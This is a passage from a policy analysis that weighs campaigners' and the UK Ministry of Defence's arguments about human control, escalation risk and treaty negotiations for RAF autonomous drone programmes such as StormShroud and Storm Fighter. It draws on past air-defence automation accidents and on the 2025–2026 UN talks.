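The most relevant examples are two accidents involving the American Patriot system in Iraq in 2003. In March a Patriot battery mistook an RAF Tornado for a missile homing in on its radar. The Tornado did not answer an electronic friend-or-foe check, the operator accepted the computer's classification, and the battery shot the aircraft down, killing both airmen. In April another battery was in automatic mode when its operator, responding to a false missile track, brought it to "ready". It fired without any further human action and killed the pilot of a US Navy F-18. These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign. The US Army had grown so confident in the automation that it had cut crews' training.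 More human control can also make a weapon less effective. After the accidents the army made crews get specific authorisation before firing, which one specialist said took Patriot "out of the fight" because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond.

Iran Air 655 fits much less well. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot the airliner down in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Automation added to the confusion because Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a navy jet that was landing. The captain had about four minutes from the first radar contact, and his crew had never used the system in combat. These details support the points about stress and complexity. But the crew disregarded correct information from the machine, and they might have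 held fire if they had trusted it more.

The evidence from Malaysia Airlines MH17, shot down over Ukraine in 2014 with 298 people aboard, is weaker still. The Buk launcher was apparently operating without its usual command vehicle and search radar, so its crew had little idea what else was in the sky. Bode and Watts say that the level of human control "remains uncertain". An Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines PS752 in 2020, killing 176 people. Bode and Watts think the Tor system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner doesn't behave like the cruise missile the crew thought they saw. A computer probably didn't choose the target, but the crew had only about ten seconds to act, couldn't reach their commanders and had been told that missiles were coming.

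Only the Patriot cases clearly show people approving or enabling a machine's mistake. The others show that people make terrible decisions when they have too little time or information, which is reason to doubt both that adding a supervisor is enough and that less automation is always safer. Because Bode and Watts chose accidents, their cases can't show how often supervision works.

### Three RAF cases

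Enemark raises similar worries about loyal wingmen, though the article cites Burt as well as Bode and Watts, so it isn't wholly independent of the campaigners' research. In the RAF's favour, the article also points out that a pilot flying near a drone has a shorter radio link than a Reaper crew working through a satellite. An enemy would find the shorter link harder to jam, and the pilot could call off an attack a few seconds sooner if a civilian appeared.

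The pilot supervising the drones would also be flying a jet in combat. Enemark describes a drone rapidly offering a list of targets and a busy pilot approving them all, including an airliner wrongly tagged as a threat. People tend to trust computers too much, and overload makes them more likely to do so. The head of the Boeing programme that produced the Ghost Bat, now one of the aircraft on offer for Storm Fighter, has acknowledged that data from the drones might overload the person supervising them. Enemark's scenarios are plausible but hypothetical, and how far they apply to the RAF depends on what the drone is doing.

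StormShroud, an unarmed jammer with little autonomy so far, is the easiest case. The RAF hasn't said whether it chooses for itself which radar to jam. Even if it does, it isn't choosing what to destroy, and someone can switch a jammer off, whereas a missile usually can't be recalled. A Typhoon pilot who attacks the radar afterwards makes a separate decision. The campaigners' standard therefore barely applies, and the MoD's applies only if jamming counts as an attack. Burt's best remaining argument is that routine autonomy in unarmed systems gradually makes people comfortable with it in armed ones. That is possible, but it is a prediction about the MoD rather than a criticism of StormShroud itself.

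A single supervisor directing several armed ACPs is a harder case. Drone Wars UK's *The Strategic Defence Review and Drone Warfare* argues that most so-called swarms are really several drones with several operators. One fighter pilot in charge of a handful of armed drones remains a plan. American officials have talked of up to five per jet. A rough calculation shows why the number matters:

share of the pilot's time = drones × targets proposed per drone per minute × minutes needed to check each one

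If each drone proposed a target every two minutes and a proper check took 20 seconds, checking targets from two drones would take up a third of the pilot's time. With five drones, it would take 50 seconds of every minute, leaving ten for flying the aircraft and avoiding threats. These figures are invented, but with any realistic ones there would be a limit to how many drones' targets one pilot could check properly.

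When a pilot is overloaded, the result depends on whether the drone needs approval to attack. If it does, the pilot will miss targets or approve them without a proper look. If it attacks unless the pilot objects, the drone has in effect selected the target, much as the Patriot did in automatic mode. The campaigners' standard would rule out this second arrangement wherever the pilot couldn't realistically keep up. The MoD might well decide the same under its own standard, but the wording doesn't require it to.

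The hardest case is an armed Storm Fighter that has lost its radio link. This is plausible because an enemy with good air defences will try to jam the link. Public descriptions of Storm Fighter leave open at least three possibilities for what it would do if it lost contact with the person directing it.

The drone could hold its fire and fly home, which would satisfy everyone. Or it could carry on and attack a target that a person had already approved. A human would still have selected the target, as with a cruise missile, and the main danger would be that the scene changes before the strike. A radar on a hilltop will probably still be there in ten minutes, but a lorry may have moved or a bus may have pulled up beside it. The campaigners' conditions would allow an attack on a fixed target after a short delay, and the MoD's almost certainly would too.

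The drone could also search an area and attack whatever matched a profile. In this case the drone selects the target, and the standards lead to different conclusions. Burt would forbid it outright if the profile came from machine learning or included people. Otherwise the campaigners would want a small area, a short time and a profile that the commander understood. Under the MoD's standard, a commander who set some limits before take-off might count as appropriately involved, but the standard does not define how tight those limits must be.

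The MoD could settle much of this by stating that an armed ACP out of contact will never attack a target no person has approved. It might object that this would tell an enemy exactly what jamming could achieve. That is a fair concern, but an enemy facing armed drones would presumably jam them anyway.

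## Do the programmes encourage escalation and an arms race?

Even a drone that always hit the right target could make the world more dangerous if it made wars easier to start or harder to contain. Drone Wars UK and the UK campaign of Stop Killer Robots fear that governments will use force more readily when none of their own people can die. They also fear that machines acting quickly, or on false signals, could widen a conflict before anyone stops them. Their third fear is that each country's drones give its rivals a reason to build their own. Campaigners often treat these claims as one, but they rest on different evidence.

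### Designed for attack?

In its 2024 strategy for ACPs, the RAF listed various tasks but emphasised "overwhelming an adversary's air defences". Drone Wars UK concludes that ACPs are "not a defensive system" and that the RAF designed them for attack from the outset.

That is a fair description of what the drones would do, but they could do it in a defensive war too. Long-range anti-aircraft missiles can reach well beyond the borders of the country that owns them, and an invading army brings its own missiles with it. If Russia seized part of a Baltic state and moved missile batteries in, NATO pilots defending that state would have to attack the batteries, by jamming or destroying them, before they could protect the troops below. The RAF presents StormShroud as a deterrent on similar grounds, since a government that expects its air defences to fail has less reason to start a war.

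However, the same drones deter only because they can attack, and they would be just as useful in a war that Britain chose to join. A rival's planners can count British drones but can't be sure how Britain intends to use them, so they may prepare for the worst. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

Another passage in the strategy is arguably better evidence for the critics. The RAF wrote that the times require it to "move beyond the caution of the post-cold war world" and to act in areas that are "overtly hostile". This passage is about the RAF's willingness to take risks and has no obvious defensive reading. But the RAF may only have meant that it must be ready to lose aircraft in a war that someone else starts.

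### The political cost of using force

Drone Wars UK argues that remote and autonomous weapons "lower the threshold for the use of armed force". A prime minister suffers politically when aircrew die or an enemy shows a captured pilot on television. If nobody is aboard, a strike that ministers would have rejected may start to look acceptable, and the public may hardly notice it.

The group's main evidence is that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones just over a decade ago, and that many states and armed groups now use them, often killing civilians. This shows that drones have spread, but not that they caused additional attacks, because some of those states would have used piloted aircraft or artillery instead.

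The British evidence comes from Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, not from any RAF autonomy project. Britain used crewed jets as well as Reapers against Islamic State, so the drones can't have made the campaign politically possible, though they may have made individual strikes easier to approve. The June 2025 strike in Syria, which became public through a newspaper, is a better example because it shows how little debate a drone strike can attract.

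Reaper is also an awkward precedent for ACPs because it mostly flew where the enemy had little chance of shooting it down. The RAF wants ACPs because it considers Reaper and its successor Protector "vulnerable" against an enemy of similar strength. A Storm Fighter would normally accompany a piloted jet, so a pilot would still be in some danger, and bombing another state's air defences is a grave step whether or not anyone is in the cockpit. The argument fits Storm Fire better, since the RAF could launch that one-way drone from about 1,000 miles away, although cruise missiles have given governments much the same option for decades.

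Uncrewed aircraft can also make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if Iran had killed a pilot. One case doesn't prove much, but it suggests that drones can make a government more willing both to take risks and to accept a loss without retaliating.

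### Speed and false signals

If drones on both sides can detect and fire at each other within seconds, officers might learn of a clash only after several exchanges, by which time each side has losses to avenge. A commander who fears reacting too slowly would also be tempted to let the software decide more. A false signal could start the same sequence. If a drone mistakes a decoy or a sensor fault for an attack and fires, the other side sees an unprovoked attack.

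Such mistakes can kill, as when an American Patriot battery responded to a false missile track in 2003 and shot down an aircraft from its own side. That accident didn't widen the conflict, because the war had already begun and the aircraft was friendly. Burt would ban weapons that are "too fast and complex" for people to control, but his examples are also air defence accidents, not drone accidents.

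Targeting software also raises concerns about speed. Drone Wars UK compares the battle-management systems that the American companies Anduril and Palantir are developing with Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used to generate targets. Britain's best-known project of this kind, Asgard, belongs to the army. Software that shortens the time between finding a target and striking it could well speed up a war, and an RAF drone might one day carry out the strike. But this possibility isn't evidence about how StormShroud or Storm Fighter would behave.

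StormShroud raises a separate problem because it is designed to create false signals. Jamming often comes just before an attack, so a radar crew whose screens suddenly fill with noise may expect one. This hardly matters in a war, but during a tense patrol near a border, the crew might fire at whatever it could still see. A piloted jamming aircraft would create the same danger, so the drone mainly adds a temptation to send jammers closer and more often. The RAF can limit this risk with strict rules on when StormShroud may transmit in peacetime, a measure that has little to do with how autonomous the drone is.

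Drone Wars UK is sceptical about how well much of this technology works. It doubts that drones have had a strategic effect in Ukraine, where it says jamming has caused thousands of small drones to crash or disappear and large ones such as the Turkish TB2 have virtually vanished from the battlefield. It also thinks military AI is far from mature. This makes a war fought at machine speed look less imminent, but it is consistent with the group's warnings about escalation. A weapon can help to start a war even if it isn't effective enough to win one, and unreliable software is more likely to misread a signal.

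Rapid escalation caused by RAF autonomy projects is still a prediction, but the MoD has no record of safely operating highly autonomous drones that it could cite in response.

### Rivals as a reason to build

In *The Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons* (2021), the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned that putting AI development ahead of international rules would leave Britain "locked into an unwinnable arms race". The paper responded to a government review of defence and foreign policy published that March. The government planned to spend at least £6.6 billion on military research and development over four years. The RAF would get more than £2 billion for its future combat aircraft programme, which was to include "swarming drones".

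The warning applied only to spending without rules, and the campaign welcomed the government's promise to help shape international standards. Little in the briefing concerned the RAF apart from the combat aircraft funding. It quoted General Sir Nick Carter, then head of the armed forces, who had said of the army that a future force of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots.

The campaign didn't explain why nobody could win such a race. One possible reason, drawn from Drone Wars UK's account of how armed drones spread, is that any lead is temporary because other states and armed groups soon acquire the same technology. This is more convincing for StormShroud than for a jet costing around $25 million, which would spread more slowly. StormShroud uses an existing small drone, and many countries could build something like it, though a good jammer is harder to copy.

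The government replies that rivals are already developing military AI. In his foreword to the 2022 Defence AI Strategy, the defence secretary wrote that AI in adversaries' hands threatened Britain and that it was "imperative that we do not cede them a vital advantage". The strategy added that adversaries would use the technology in ways Britain considers unethical and unsafe. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review makes a similar argument, that competitors are advancing and may not accept British ethical limits.

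Burt told the Lords committee that this argument amounted to "if we don't do this, then others will". He objected that the same reasoning could justify any advanced weapon, since any new technology could be a threat in an enemy's hands. He thought the government hadn't seriously considered alternatives such as reducing tensions or working with other countries to control the technology. On the claim about adversaries' ethics, he wrote that "we know no such thing", because little information was available about Russian or Chinese doctrine on military AI.

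Burt is right that the argument has no obvious stopping point. If a rival's progress is enough to justify a British weapon, ministers never have to show that the weapon counters a specific threat. They probably could for StormShroud, because Russia has dense air defences. Letting an armed drone choose its own targets is much harder to justify on those grounds, since a rival's willingness to do so doesn't show that Britain would gain by copying it.

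His point about ethics is less convincing now. A lack of information about Russian doctrine is no reason to expect restraint, and Russia's conduct in Ukraine gives plenty of reason to doubt it. Drone Wars UK itself describes Russia and Ukraine as firing large one-way drones at each other's major cities. But the government also has to explain why a British drone with looser human control would be a good response to Russia's conduct.

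Neither side has good evidence of how rivals respond to Britain in particular. British ministers openly cite other countries' programmes to justify their own, but an arms race also requires rivals to react to Britain, and the critics haven't shown Russian or Chinese officials reacting to British drones. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes an arms race that is speeding up the development and use of autonomous weapons. The ICRC doesn't belong to the Stop Killer Robots coalition, so its view carries some independent weight, but it describes a worldwide trend rather than the effect of British programmes.

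Britain is also a small part of that trend. In 2023 the head of the US Air Force put its likely fleet of collaborative combat aircraft at about 1,000, assuming two for each of 200 new fighters and two for each of 300 F-35s. Storm Fighter's initial budget would buy about 16 aircraft. Russian planners would have to worry about the American fleet whatever Britain did. Storm Fighter would therefore have little effect on the pace of the arms race or on who wins it.

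### The treaty the campaigners want

This is why campaigners want countries to accept limits together. Their proposed treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and would require states to keep control of all others. It would probably not restrict StormShroud, and it would still allow an armed Storm Fighter to attack a radar or an aircraft under suitable limits. But it would forbid the RAF to let the same drone search for and attack people.

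Britain holds that existing international humanitarian law, the rules on the conduct of war, is enough to regulate autonomous weapons. That law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Britain published its process for these reviews in 2016 and said in 2024 that it would adapt them to recent advances in weapons technology.

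Burt replied that autonomous weapons would create situations that the drafters of the existing rules never imagined. He also argued that governments stretch the law when it suits them, citing American, Israeli and Russian practice. He wanted a treaty to clarify the grey areas and make the use of weapons outside human control a war crime. The reviews are a safeguard, but Britain reviews its own weapons, and the rules it applies don't specify how much human control is enough.

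Verifying compliance is the harder problem for the campaigners. If an upgrade can remove the need for human approval, as Burt argues, inspectors could count another country's drones but would struggle to know which software they would run in a war. A treaty that Russia ignored could also lose members. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the ban on anti-personnel mines, citing the Russian threat. Treaties without the major military powers can still change what other countries buy and what allies will tolerate, but they are less useful for stopping an arms race between rivals.

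### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement to which they can add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a new protocol. They last adopted one in 2003.

Britain has strongly supported this forum but has been much less enthusiastic about using it to negotiate a treaty. In September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany, declared that a draft was ready for negotiation. According to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Britain didn't join them, although Keir Starmer had complained a year earlier that armed forces were using AI "without agreed rules". That November, an MP asked whether the government supported treaty negotiations in 2027, and the minister Stephen Doughty answered that the CCW was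 "the appropriate forum", according to Parallel Parliament. The United Kingdom's *Working paper* (2025), from the same month, called the draft a basis for "further discussions and deliberations".

In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements for a future instrument, including a requirement for human judgement and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute. The major powers remained far apart at the preparatory meeting that followed, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. China supported developing rules but didn't say which. Britain warmly welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support",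 without calling for treaty negotiations.

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 states voted on 29 October for a UN resolution urging the CCW to start negotiations. Only Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained. Britain did not vote against it. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had asked states to support a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and dismissed anything weaker as a waste of resources.

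The review conference in Geneva in November produced a weaker result. The proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and midway through the week Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened overnight. By about two in the morning on 21 November, the "protocol" had become an "instrument" of uncertain legal force, but Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later both phrases had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press gives a similar account of the result in ABC News' *Nations at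 UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, however, called the agreement a "significant achievement".

Neither account names Britain among the states that weakened the text. But Britain had asked for a consensus mandate within the CCW and got one, which meant Russia and the United States still had a veto. The government can fairly say that it kept the talks alive, but it can't easily cite the lack of agreed rules as a reason to press ahead with autonomous weapons while it declines to call for treaty negotiations.

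The new talks are due to finish in 2028, a year after Brontanax's planned first flight, so the RAF will probably settle much of Storm Fighter's design before any treaty could bind it.
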